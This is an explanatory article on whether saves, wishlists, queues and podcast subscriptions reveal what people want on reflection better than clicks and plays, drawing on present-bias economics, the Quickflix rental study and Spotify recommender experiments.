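# Saves, Bookmarks and Wishlists as Evidence of What People Want on Reflection

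## What are saves and bookmarks thought to reveal?

Most large online services let people save things for later. A reader bookmarks an article, a shopper adds a lamp to a wishlist, a listener subscribes to a podcast, and they never reopen some of what they save. The same services record what people open, play and scroll through. Companies and researchers use both kinds of record to infer what users want, and the two can lead to different conclusions.

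At lunch, a woman comes across a three-hour documentary about the Mekong river and taps "watch later". After dinner she opens the same app, scrolls past the documentary, and watches short clips of cooking disasters until she goes to bed. The service now has a record of one save and perhaps ninety plays. Should it base tomorrow's home page recommendations on the save or the plays?

### How a recommender learns from behaviour

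A recommender system fills the page by picking a few items from a very large stock and ordering them for one user. On social media, these systems largely determine who sees a given post or video, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains.

Each time a user sees an item, a recommender system logs what the user did, such as clicking, liking, replying, watching for forty seconds or moving on. From many such records, a statistical model learns to estimate how likely a user is to take each of those actions on an item they haven't seen before. Many systems also use other people's records, a technique called collaborative filtering. If people who watched the same clips as a user went on to watch a certain prank video, the system raises its estimate that this user will watch it too.

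The service then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and ranks items by the total. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this method at Twitter, the first major social media platform to publish its formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, describes a weighted sum as the typical core of a feed, often with hundreds of further terms.

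The weight someone chooses to give a save can change which video ranks first, even when the predictions about the woman stay the same. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model gives her a 40% chance of clicking on the next clip and a 1% chance of saving it. For a second documentary, it gives a 5% chance of a click and a 20% chance of a save. If only clicks count, the clip scores 0.40 and the documentary 0.05. If a save counts twice as much as a click, the documentary scores 0.45 and the clip 0.42. In the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2026, the model predicts fifteen kinds of action. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists them, and they include likes, clicks, time spent on a post and following its author, but not bookmarking.

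*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) states the premise of this kind of training, that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value, but finds it imperfect because behavioural records over-represent fast, emotional reactions. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), researchers mostly evaluate recommenders on the same premise, treating what users do as the ground truth for whether they are satisfied. A system that learned from the woman's clips would pass such an evaluation if she clicked on more clips.

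### What choices show

Economists use the term *revealed preference* for the premise that what people choose shows what they want. Paul Samuelson proposed a radical form of it in 1938, defining preference through choice and leaving out mental states altogether. In the simplest version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), X is at least as good as Y for a person if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y.

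The rule applies to both of her choices. In the evening, the documentary and the clips were both a tap away and she picked the clips, so the clips were at least as good. At lunch, she could have scrolled on, but she saved the documentary, choosing to watch it some other time over not watching it at all. The two choices don't strictly contradict each other because she was choosing from different options, and the rule doesn't determine which set of options should matter to a recommender.

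Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, describe the same difficulty with present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. A person with this habit makes one choice in advance and the opposite one on the spot, which gives her two competing sets of revealed preferences. Her choices alone can't show which set represents her real interests.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips at a party to show how inferring enjoyment from behavior can go wrong. A guest eats nearly all the chips, and the well-meaning host takes this as proof of enjoyment and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away. In their mathematical model, a platform that aims only at its users' welfare can still leave them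 worse off, because it infers their welfare from how long they stay.

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) recall a 2014 conference talk in which Neil Hunt pointed out that Netflix's key measure, people watching films, could not distinguish between viewers who get value from the service and viewers with an addiction.

### What people want on reflection

The guest who wanted the bowl gone had a *reflective preference*, or endorsed preference, meaning one that a person holds after thinking it over and is content to hold. Some philosophers set a much stricter standard. For Richard Arneson, a person's ideally considered preferences are those she would have after thorough deliberation with all the relevant information, "in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors". Probably no one has ever been in that state, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia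 of Philosophy, there is no easy way to work out what a given person would want in it. The looser definition is enough for discussing a saved documentary, though it doesn't explain what gives an endorsement its authority.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, had participants score articles twice on a 100-point scale, once for how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each one and once for how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. The first score gives a person's *actual preference* and the second their *ideal preference*. Someone might ideally want careful political reporting but actually be drawn to opinion clickbait. Kleinberg and colleagues use "actual" in nearly the opposite sense, for the preferences of the thoughtful, long-run self. Ideal preferences are self-reported, and people may flatter themselves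 when they give them, so they are fallible evidence of what people want on reflection.

Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations when a recommender's user says one thing and does another. She may misunderstand her own desires, for example by thinking of herself as someone who watches documentaries when she isn't. In that case, the designers do better to ignore what she says and go by what she plays. Or she may be unhappy with how she spends her evenings and want to change, in which case recommendations based on past plays will only strengthen the habit she wants to lose. Ekstrand and Willemsen were writing about stated wishes. A save is harder to classify because it is an action that closely resembles stating a wish.

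### Ways of setting something aside

A *consumption signal* is behaviour that a service records while someone takes in an item, such as a click, a play or viewing time. An *aspirational signal* is behaviour it records when someone sets an item aside for later or commits to it in advance, such as a save, a bookmark, a queue entry, a wishlist entry or a subscription.

The distinction is older than social media. In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (1998), Oard and Kim separated "examination", which begins and ends within a single session, from "retention", which suggests some intention to use the item in future. They first classed purchases and paid subscriptions as examination, but moved both to retention, alongside bookmarking and saving, in the fuller framework of *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*.

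Bookmarks appealed to engineers early on. Siteseer, a recommender from the 1990s, compared users' bookmark folders and suggested pages from the folders that overlapped most. *A Connection-Centric Survey of Recommender Systems Research* describes bookmarks as less noisy than mouse clicks, which may be random, but adds that they don't capture what a user dislikes. If someone hasn't bookmarked a film about the Danube, nobody can tell whether they would hate it or have never come across it.

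The table below sorts six common aspirational signals by what they typically require of the user, though details vary by service.

| Signal | Effort | Cost | Who can see it | Delay before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bookmark | One tap, more with a label or folder | None | The user and the service | Open-ended |
| "Watch later" | One or two taps | None | Usually the user and the service | Hours to weeks, at least in intention |
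| Queue | A tap, plus any reordering | A place in the line; on a rental plan, part of the fee | Usually the user and the service | Until the item's turn comes |
| Wishlist | One tap | None until purchase, then the full price | The user, often friends and family | Until a sale, a payday or a birthday |
| Public board | A tap and a choice of board | No money, perhaps some reputation | Anyone | Open-ended |
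| Subscription | One tap, or a payment form | Nothing, or a recurring fee | Varies; creators can often see it | From the next release onwards |

Oard and Kim suggest that a user who makes the effort to write an informative title for a bookmark, or to open a new folder for one email, probably values that item more than the ones left in the default place. The comparison has to be with the same user's other items, because some people file everything. Spending money is a stronger sign than effort, and they count a purchase as extremely strong evidence of value. Saves to a public board are harder to interpret because other people can see them. The user may be showing off, which is only one of the reasons for saving that have little to do with later use. Unlike the other signals, a subscription covers a whole series, including episodes that haven't been made yet.

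These records are especially interesting because of the delay between saving something and using it. Beshears and colleagues remark that one can ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat, but that it is hard to observe that plan in anything she does. A "watch later" list is an observable plan of this sort, and services hold a great many of them.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) grades signals on four scales: impulsive to deliberative, effortless to onerous, inferred to stated preference, and ambiguous to clear. The first scale describes the user's state of mind, and the last describes how confidently one can interpret a signal. Bookmarks are at the deliberative end of the first scale, along with long comments, surveys and user controls, while resharing a link without opening it is at the impulsive end. People in the industry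 seem to share this intuition. Cunningham and colleagues group bookmarking with following a producer and registering for an event as "high-intent" actions.

The placement is a judgement, supported by examples but not measurements. Bookmarks also appear on none of the other three scales, so the Knight-Georgetown Institute does not count them among the clear signals. It lists follows, which are similar to subscriptions, as ambiguous because people also follow accounts they dislike to monitor them. It lists purchases as ambiguous too, because people sometimes buy on impulse. Long watch time is at the deliberative end with bookmarks, which counts against treating all consumption as mindless. If the woman had watched three hours of the Mekong, playing it would have been at least as deliberate as saving it.

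Saves are also subject to ordinary sources of error. Beshears and colleagues name five conditions under which choices become a poor guide to a person's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. An evening of clips that start by themselves fits the first condition well. But the woman had limited personal experience of the film she saved, since she had not seen it, and marketing may have influenced her too if she saved it because of a good trailer.

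### Three claims to test

The case for learning from saves depends on three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Later sections test each claim.

One claim is that people save different kinds of things from those they consume, and that the difference is predictable. Saving more than they have time for would not be enough to support this claim. Testing it requires records of both saves and consumption for the same people, and it means accounting for mundane explanations, such as a three-hour film being too long for a lunch break. If people mostly save things they would have watched anyway and then watch them on Saturday, the claim is false and a save is equivalent to a delayed click.

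People's saves can differ from their viewing history without pointing towards what they endorse. Someone who saves forty sofas while furnishing a flat has a save list quite unlike her viewing history, but the difference may only reflect her need for a sofa. To test whether saves point towards what people endorse, a researcher needs a measure of reflective preference other than saves. The most obvious is the person's own considered answer, which has all the weaknesses of self-reports.

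The claim that matters most to designers is that systems which learn from saves serve people better. In the cleanest test, researchers would give only some users recommendations that draw on saves, then judge the outcome by something other than saves or clicks. The claim could be false even if the other two are true. The woman may sincerely endorse documentaries and still not want six of them on her home page at eleven at night. Users who learn that saves affect their feed may also start saving things just to change it. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found people already steering their feeds with deliberate clicks and quick skips.

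A feed that learned from saves could serve people better even if saves don't show what they endorse on reflection. A save might simply be a less noisy sign of interest than a click, which is how Siteseer treated bookmarks.

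## Why do people queue one thing and watch another?

The woman who saved the Mekong documentary at lunch preferred clips of cooking disasters by dinner, though she had learned nothing new about the documentary in between. Economists often attribute this kind of switch to present bias. Their usual formula has only two parameters and predicts which kinds of things people will put off.

### The arithmetic of present bias

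Someone who discounts the future at a steady rate multiplies the value of a pleasure by the same factor, δ, slightly below one, for each day she has to wait. Moving two films a week nearer raises the value of both in the same proportion, so she still prefers the same one, however impatient she is.

The quasi-hyperbolic formula adds a second factor, β, which applies once to everything that isn't happening now. *Four days later in Cincinnati* credits the formula to Phelps and Pollak in 1968, and credits Laibson, O'Donoghue and Rabin with making it popular. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, gives it in this form:

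U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what a person gets from the present period, u₁ is what she will get from the next one, and so on. If β equals 1, she discounts the future at a constant rate. If β is below 1, she also discounts everything after the present period by an extra proportion, which is the same for tomorrow as for next year.

Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1 (these numbers are invented too), so the woman halves the value of anything that comes later, however long the delay. An action film gives her 6 units of enjoyment while she watches it. A documentary gives her 3 while she watches and 5 afterwards, from what she learned.

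| | Action film | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for tonight | 6 | 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 |
| Choosing for next week | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × (3 + 5) = 4 |

When she chooses for next week, β shrinks every number by the same proportion, so the ranking still depends on comparing 6 with 8. When she chooses for tonight, β shrinks only the documentary's later benefits, so she prefers the action film, but this calculation doesn't show that her earlier ranking was the right one.

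The same reversal happens for any β below 0.6. Laibson reports that he, Repetto and Tobacman estimated β at 0.70 from US households' savings, spending and credit card debt. At that value, the documentary would still score higher tonight, by 6.5 to 6. So a present-biased person abandons only the worthy plans where the two options were fairly close to begin with, or where most of the benefit comes late.

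If she regularly abandons her plans, it is odd that she keeps making them. Laibson (2018) sorts people by what they expect of their future selves. A sophisticated planner knows that she will be present-biased, while a naive one expects to carry out her patient plans, however often she has failed to. A partly naive planner foresees some bias, but less than she will have. Partial naivety is enough to keep the woman saving. If her β is 0.5 but she believes it will be 0.8, she expects to prefer the documentary to the action film on the night, by 7 to 6.

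People make this kind of mistake even when it costs them money. Laibson cites figures from DellaVigna and Malmendier showing that gym members paid about $75 a month and went about four times, or about $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 each time. Saving a film for later is free, so the woman has even less reason to notice that her forecasts are wrong.

A naive planner saves a film because she expects to watch it. A sophisticated planner may save the same film because she wishes she would watch it, or because she has found a way to make herself watch it. The service logs all of these saves the same way.

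Watching clips every evening does not by itself show present bias. Ericson and Laibson use a wider term, "present-focused preferences", for all models in which people give priority to what they experience now, and they point out that people with such preferences can still have consistent plans. To find a reversal, a researcher has to compare what people choose in advance with what they choose on the spot.

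### Choosing films in advance

Many early experiments made this comparison with money. Laibson recalls one from 1981 in which Thaler asked people how much they would want later instead of $15 today. An answer of $20 in a month implies a discount rate of 345% a year, while $100 in ten years implies only 19%. But O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress that discounting depends on when people benefit from something, not when they are paid, and few people spend $15 the moment they receive it. Films are better for this comparison because people get most of the fun of an action film while watching it.

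In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people make real choices between lowbrow and highbrow films. Some chose several films at once, so they would see some of them only after a delay. Others chose one film at a time. The researchers treated the lowbrow films as vices, which offer a small reward now but a large drawback later, and the highbrow films as virtues, which have a small drawback now but a large reward later.

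Laibson describes a study in which participants chose from 24 videos, some classed as lowbrow, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and others as highbrow, such as *Schindler's List*. When choosing for the same night, 66% picked a lowbrow film, compared with 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that. Laibson shows that the formula can reproduce this switch with β at 0.5, but he picked the enjoyment values to make it work, so the exercise illustrates the theory without testing it.

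Besides present bias, a preference for variety affected choices in the experiment, as Read and colleagues had expected. People who choose several things together tend to pick more variety than people who choose each one just before they consume it. People who usually choose lowbrow films will therefore tend to add some highbrow ones for variety alone. Read and Loewenstein (1995) had already studied this preference for variety in *Diversification Bias*.

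A taste for variety could account for a good deal of the drop. Suppose the same people chose films for all three evenings at once, and everyone wanted next Wednesday's film to be the opposite kind from tonight's. The 34% who took a highbrow film tonight would then take a lowbrow one next week, which is close to the 37% who actually did. But a taste for variety can't explain why two thirds of them put the lowbrow film first.

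People often save in batches. Someone who adds nine films to a list at once may include two documentaries for balance, and the service will record both as films she wants to watch, even if she has little interest in watching them.

Labelling films as vices is also questionable. In a blog post, *More on Netflix*, Farrell (2004) printed an email from Hunt Stilwell, who had given up Netflix's postal DVD service after renting too many worthy films. Stilwell recognised the pattern from the experiment but doubted that the two kinds of film differ much in their drawbacks, except perhaps in wasted time.

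Experiments with food and drink avoid some of this trouble. Laibson reports that when Read and van Leeuwen offered fruit or chocolate, 74% of participants chose fruit for the following week, while 70% chose chocolate for the same day. In another experiment, very thirsty people chose between some juice now and twice as much in five minutes, and 60% took the smaller drink. When both drinks were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% took the smaller one. Both options were juice, so the reversal doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is good for them.

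In the snack experiment, Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* also reports that people's appetite when they chose had a significant effect on what they chose for later. What someone saves at lunch may therefore reflect their mood at the time as much as what they play in the evening reflects their mood then. In the laboratory studies in Milkman's *Studies of Intrapersonal Conflict and its Implications* (2009), people who were unsure what the future would bring leaned further towards indulgent options.

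### What renters did with their discs

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It studies customers of Quickflix, then Australia's second-largest online DVD rental company. Customers on the most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked. Each customer kept an ordered queue of films online, and when they returned a disc, Quickflix posted the highest available film in the queue.

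This arrangement separates the two kinds of choice, because a customer arranges the queue for some future evening but picks a disc off the shelf for tonight. The records cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals from March to June 2006, and a disc stayed out for 12 days on average.

Milkman and colleagues call things with mainly long-term benefits *should* goods and things with mainly short-term value *want* goods. To place films on a scale between the two, they used ratings from an earlier project in which 145 American volunteers each scored 60 films drawn at random from a list of 1,040. The volunteers rated each film from 1 to 7 as a should and again as a want, and the film's position on the scale was its should score minus its want score.

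Quickflix stocked 500 of those films. Milkman and colleagues used a regression to relate a film's score to its genre, age, classification and similar facts, then estimated scores for all 17,258 titles in the company's database. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning Australian documentary from 1942 about the war in Papua New Guinea, was at the "should" end, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, was at the "want" end.

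These scores are rough. Eight or nine people rated a typical film, and the regression explained 44% of the variation in their average scores. Five research assistants who rated the same 500 films separately produced similar results, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two sets of scores. Nobody asked Quickflix's customers which films they thought they should watch, and a retired soldier, for example, may have rented *Kokoda Frontline* purely for pleasure.

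If customers are present-biased, we would expect them to keep "should" films longer, and they did. The same customer held a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation closer it was to the "should" end of the scale, after controlling for its length, its place in the queue, and the day and week when Quickflix posted it. That is roughly six hours on a 12-day rental. The gap was larger between films near opposite extremes. The regression predicts that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 17% longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, or about a day and a half.

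Milkman and colleagues also looked for cases where customers reversed the order they had planned. They examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had queued and received in the same order, and probably could have watched in either order. In 1,478 of these pairs, the customer returned the second film first. This happened in 13.3% of pairs when the first film was the more should-like of the two, and in 11.3% when it was the less should-like. Controlling for film length and differences between customers narrows the gap from 2 to 1.3 percentage points.

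Both effects are in the direction that present bias predicts. The holding-time estimate is more than eleven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, while the estimates for reversals are less precise. But both effects are small. By the percentages above, about 670 of the 1,478 reversals went against the prediction: the customer queued the more want-like film first but returned the other one first. Most of the time, people changed the order for some other reason, or for no particular reason.

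Milkman and colleagues ran a separate regression for each customer who had rented enough films, and the link between should scores and holding time was positive for only 55% of them. With about 26 rentals per customer, each estimate is very noisy, so 55% can't be taken as the share of customers who were present-biased. About half of the coefficients would be positive if nobody had any bias, and the share might well be 55% if everybody had a slight bias. The average effect in these regressions was larger, at nearly 5% per standard deviation, but the customers in them rented more than most.

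The records may understate the effect. Errors in the should scores would tend to make any link with holding time look weaker than it is. For some pairs in the reversal test, the customer had no real choice, because the second disc was still in the post when the first went back. The records of holding times also begin only when a disc leaves the warehouse. A reader who commented on Farrell's post argued that the real delay happens earlier, when customers keep moving the depressing must-see films down the queue, perhaps so far that they never reach the front.

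Quickflix knew when customers returned discs, but not whether they had watched them. A customer who returned *Kokoda Frontline* unopened after a fortnight looks the same in the records as one who finally watched it.

So a should film in the queue predicted what the customer would watch next slightly less well than a want film did. This supports only a modest version of the first of the three claims, that people save and consume different things in a predictable way. A recommender that ignored the difference would have made few extra mistakes in predicting the order in which Quickflix customers returned their films.

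### Other explanations for the dust

Milkman and colleagues found that should films were slightly less popular than want films, which suggests that customers didn't keep highbrow films longer because they loved them. If customers were watching these films twice, lending them to a neighbour or spreading them over several evenings out of love, one would expect them to rent such films more often. Adding popularity to the regressions hardly changed the results, and the holding-time effect was over 30% larger among the 200 most popular titles.

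Popularity is an imperfect test of this explanation, because the few people who like an unpopular film may love it. But renters' own accounts also count against the explanation. Milkman and colleagues asked people who had rented DVDs why they had returned a want film before a should film they had rented first. Of the 121 who gave a reason, only 4.1% said they held on to the should film because they liked it so much more.

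A more serious rival explanation is that people are waiting for the right moment. Someone may rarely be in the mood for a film about genocide and still be glad to have one in the house when the mood comes, so keeping *Schindler's List* for a month would be sensible. In the survey, 31.4% of the renters gave this reason, while 64.5% said the want film was more appealing when the time came to choose. The survey offered only three answers, and people who put off a worthy film have an obvious motive to say they are saving it.

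Milkman and colleagues tested whether customers were procrastinating by looking at how their behavior changed with experience. They reasoned that people who held should films for good reason would keep doing so, while people who were putting them off might learn to do it less. The extra holding time did shrink with experience. A standard deviation on the should scale added 2.1% to the holding time for a customer with average experience, and 1.3% for one whose rental count was a standard deviation higher. Experienced customers also ordered slightly more highbrow films, though the increase was not statistically significant, so the gap did not shrink simply because they had stopped ordering them.

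One of Farrell's commenters gave a possible example of such learning. She reordered her queue so that she never had more than one "virtue" film at home at a time. Her classics and foreign films still sat at home longer than the fun ones, but she was watching far more of them than before she joined Netflix. In Laibson's terms, she was a sophisticated planner who used the queue to help her follow through on her plans.

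The evidence of learning is limited, though. The effect on reversals also shrank with experience, but not by a statistically significant amount. In separate regressions for 1,900 frequent renters, the gap narrowed with experience for 51.4% of them. If each renter's gap were equally likely to narrow or widen, a share at least that high would occur by chance about one time in nine. Customers might also learn which highbrow films they are likely to be in the mood for, which would shrink the gap without any change in self-control.

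People may also put off films that take more effort to watch. In the regression that breaks holding time down by genre, customers did not keep documentaries significantly longer after allowing for other attributes, even though being a documentary raised a film's should score more than any other genre did. They kept foreign films about 5% longer, the largest effect of any genre, although foreign films did not score significantly higher on the should scale. Subtitles are hard work at the end of the day, and another of Farrell's commenters admitted, "to my enduring regret", to having often passed over subtitled classics for gory trash.

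If people skip what they queued because it takes effort to watch, the cause could be present bias, which makes people give too much weight to immediate effort as well as immediate pleasure. It could equally be that people misjudge, when they fill the queue, how tired they will be when they watch. The regret in that comment is consistent with both explanations, but a recommender might respond to them differently, because a person who misjudges her energy might be happy with the same documentary on a Sunday morning.

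Quickflix's records are kept by account, and a couple or family may share one. If one partner fills the queue with Bergman films and the other picks what to watch on Friday, the account shows a reversal even though neither has changed their mind. One of Farrell's commenters, a parent, had put an eight-year-old in charge of the queue and reported that the discs now went back quickly.

The Quickflix result comes from one company over four months, but it has remained the standard reference. Thirteen years later, Kleinberg and colleagues cited it for films when they listed evidence of inconsistent preferences in different settings. Streaming services could repeat the test using exact viewing times instead of return dates, and include films that people queue but never start.

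The closest parallel concerns magazines. Oster and Scott Morton found that worthy magazines cost more by subscription, relative to their newsstand price, than magazines that readers buy on impulse. Laibson's examples are *Foreign Affairs*, which sells disproportionately by subscription, and *People*, which sells disproportionately at the newsstand. Readers seem willing to pay to commit themselves to *Foreign Affairs* in advance, but this doesn't show that they read it when it arrives.

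### One more clip

Present bias can explain why the woman chose clips over the documentary, but it is less helpful for explaining why she watched ninety of them. Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model is more useful for that. It splits the user into two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the ones that count.

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app at all, based on what it expects to gain from the whole visit.
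2. While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average and costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
3. After each item, system 2 wants to go on with probability q. Otherwise it is done, and from then on it gets nothing from further items, though each one still costs W.
4. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves straight on to the next one without making a decision. If it doesn't appeal to system 1, system 2 is in control and leaves if it is done.

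Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness", after the British word for food that makes people want another bite.

The average number of unwanted items, E, follows from the last rule. Once system 2 is done, there is a probability 1 − p that the item just watched has no pull and the user leaves at once. With probability p, she watches one more item and is then in the same position again. So E = p(1 + E), which gives E = p/(1 − p).

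On average, she watches one unwanted item when p is 0.5, nine when p is 0.9, and 99 when p is 0.99. Small improvements in a platform's ability to hold attention therefore add far more unwanted viewing when p is already high. Autoplay is one such improvement, since it removes a moment when system 2 might have taken over.

By similar reasoning, the average number of items she watches while still interested is 1/(1 − q). The average session is the sum of the two:

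session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

A platform can observe the total but not how it divides. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, so each wanted item leaves the user 2 better off and each unwanted one leaves her 1 worse off. These two invented users have the same average session length.

| User | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
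| Happy | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Stuck | 0.75 | 6/7 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

An experiment that finds longer sessions doesn't show that users are getting more value. If the platform starts by showing the second user content with no moreishness, she watches 4 items on average and gets a value of 8. As the platform makes its content more moreish, her sessions lengthen towards 12 items and every test looks like a success, but the value she gets falls to zero. If p rises any further, system 2 expects a loss from each visit, and she stops opening the app.

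Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they prove that when a platform varies only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero value. The result assumes that the user correctly estimates what a visit is worth to her. Someone as naive about her own habits as the gym members might keep opening the app well past the point where its value to her reaches zero.

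Moreish content can also be good for people. In another of their examples, the more moreish items are also more valuable, so longer sessions go with happier users, up to a point. Session length can also mislead when impulse plays no part, for instance if a platform replaces one short instructional video with a series of long ones that teach the same thing. The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate p for any real service.

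They do suggest how a platform might find out. It could ask users how long they had meant to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. It could check how often people come back, since long sessions combined with fewer visits point to high moreishness. It could also interrupt the feed with a suggested break. Users who were still interested would carry on afterwards, while many of those who had stayed only on impulse would leave.

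Kleinberg and colleagues don't discuss saves, but in their model a save would be better evidence than a play if system 2 made it. The woman's save at lunch may well meet that condition, but people also save clips in the middle of a long scroll, with hardly more thought than they give to letting the next one play.

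## What changes when podcasts are recommended by subscriptions instead of plays?

Podcasts are well suited to comparing what people plan to hear with what they play, because an app records both for the same show. When someone subscribes to a Vietnamese course, the app also logs whether she plays the episodes and for how long. Quickflix knew only when a customer returned a disc. Yang, Sobolev and colleagues (2019), in *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices*, chose podcasts partly because listeners have traditionally subscribed to the shows they plan to hear, then played the episodes as they came out.

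Plays and subscriptions both have weaknesses as evidence of what listeners want. According to Spotify's *Introducing a New Standard for Podcast Plays and Upgraded Creator Analytics Experience*, the company now counts a play once someone has listened or watched for thirty seconds. That filters out accidental starts, but a listener who gives up after a minute counts the same as one who hears the whole episode. A subscription stays in place until someone cancels it, so it can outlast the listener's interest.

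*Current Challenges and Future Directions in Podcast Information Access* (2021) still treats subscribing as reliable evidence that a user is interested in a show. Spotify's figures, reported in Podnews' *Fiction podcasts get completed more than tech ones*, support this on average. People who follow a show (Spotify's term for subscribing) hear four times as many of its episodes as people who don't. Keen listeners are more likely to follow a show in the first place, so the figure doesn't show that following makes people listen more. The average could also include many followers who never listen.

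### One model for each signal

A recommender trained on plays and one trained on subscriptions can rank the same two shows in opposite orders, much as changing the weight on saves changed whether the clip or the documentary ranked first.

*Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (Nazari, Chandar and colleagues, 2022) compared podcast recommenders trained on subscriptions with ones trained on plays, on a live platform with millions of users. What people listened to differed substantially depending on the signal, and people engaged differently with different types of podcast. The paper concludes that training on plays can tilt recommendations towards certain types of show, put some categories at a disadvantage and undermine users' "aspirational interests".

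*A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) contrasts the immediate consumption that plays record with the long-term goals behind podcast subscriptions, such as learning a language or getting the news. These examples illustrate why people subscribe, but they don't establish which categories gained or lost in the experiment.

The podcast experiment is better evidence than Quickflix's records that the gap between what people plan and what they consume can matter, because changing the signal behind the recommendations changed what people heard. It is weaker evidence that subscriptions reflect what people endorse, because if aspirations are measured by subscriptions, a model trained on plays will match them less well almost by definition.

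A show's format could produce a similar split even if listeners' aspirations played no part. A listener may subscribe to a daily news programme to avoid searching for it every morning, and play a single interview without subscribing because she wanted only that episode. *Current Challenges and Future Directions in Podcast Information Access* notes that listening patterns also depend on how often a show comes out and how long its episodes are. A subscriber can play about thirty new episodes a month of a daily show but only one of a monthly show. To separate format from aspiration, a researcher could ask listeners how much they would ideally listen to each show, then check which model came closer to their answers.

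### Follows and plays can rise together

A model trained on subscriptions need not reduce listening. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) recommended podcasts to some Spotify users with a model that predicted which shows they would follow, and recommended popular shows to a control group. The sole aim was to increase podcast listening. The personalised recommendations raised podcast streams by 28.9% but reduced the variety in each person's podcast listening by 11.5%.

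The experiment covered about 900,000 users in seventeen countries, so the rise in streams is unlikely to be due to chance. But Holtz and colleagues compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, not with those of a model trained on plays, which might have raised streams even more. The effects also faded quickly once the recommendations stopped. If people had started following shows they seriously planned to hear, more of the extra listening would probably have lasted.

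*Recommending Podcasts for Cold-Start Users Based on Music Listening and Taste* (Nazari, Charbuillet and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in a test with 800,000 users: minutes listened and new follows both rose by about half. The two papers share authors and a similar approach, so they may not be fully independent evidence. Still, both suggest that improving weak recommendations increases both follows and plays. The two signals are more likely to conflict over which shows to recommend than over how much people listen in total.

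### Matching the mix of recommendations to the listener

To balance the two signals, Nazari, Chandar and colleagues used *calibration*, which matches the mix of recommendations to a user's mix of interests. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) credits the term to Steck, who introduced it in 2018 with an example from films. If someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, about 70% of her recommendations should be romances and 30% action films. A system that picks the films with the highest predicted scores may show her only romances.

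Most systems calibrate after the main model has scored the items. They choose the list that does best on a formula with two parts:

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × C

Relevance is the sum of the model's predicted scores for the items on the list. C is a penalty for having the wrong mix, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the penalty counts. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

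C = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the share a category should have, q is the share it has on the list, and the sum runs over all categories. C is zero when the two sets of shares match.

The formula doesn't determine where the target shares come from, and that choice brings back the question of plays against subscriptions. Suppose the woman who saved the Mekong documentary plays comedies 90% of the time and language courses 10% of the time, but subscribes to equal numbers of each. With natural logarithms, two lists of ten recommendations get these penalties:

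| List | Target from her plays (90% comedy) | Target from her subscriptions (50% comedy) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 comedies, 1 course | 0 | 0.51 |
| 5 comedies, 5 courses | 0.37 | 0 |

Calibrating recommendations to her plays would give her one course and nine comedies. This would keep the course from disappearing altogether, which may be worth something, but it would also preserve whatever habits produced the plays. Calibrating to her subscriptions would give her five courses, which may be more than she wants on a Friday night.

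Nazari, Chandar and colleagues report that calibration can help satisfy diverse interests. They probably tested this on recorded data, not on listeners who received the calibrated lists. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed 53 papers, including this one, and found only one that tested calibration on live users. That test was by another team and concerned how popular the recommended items should be.

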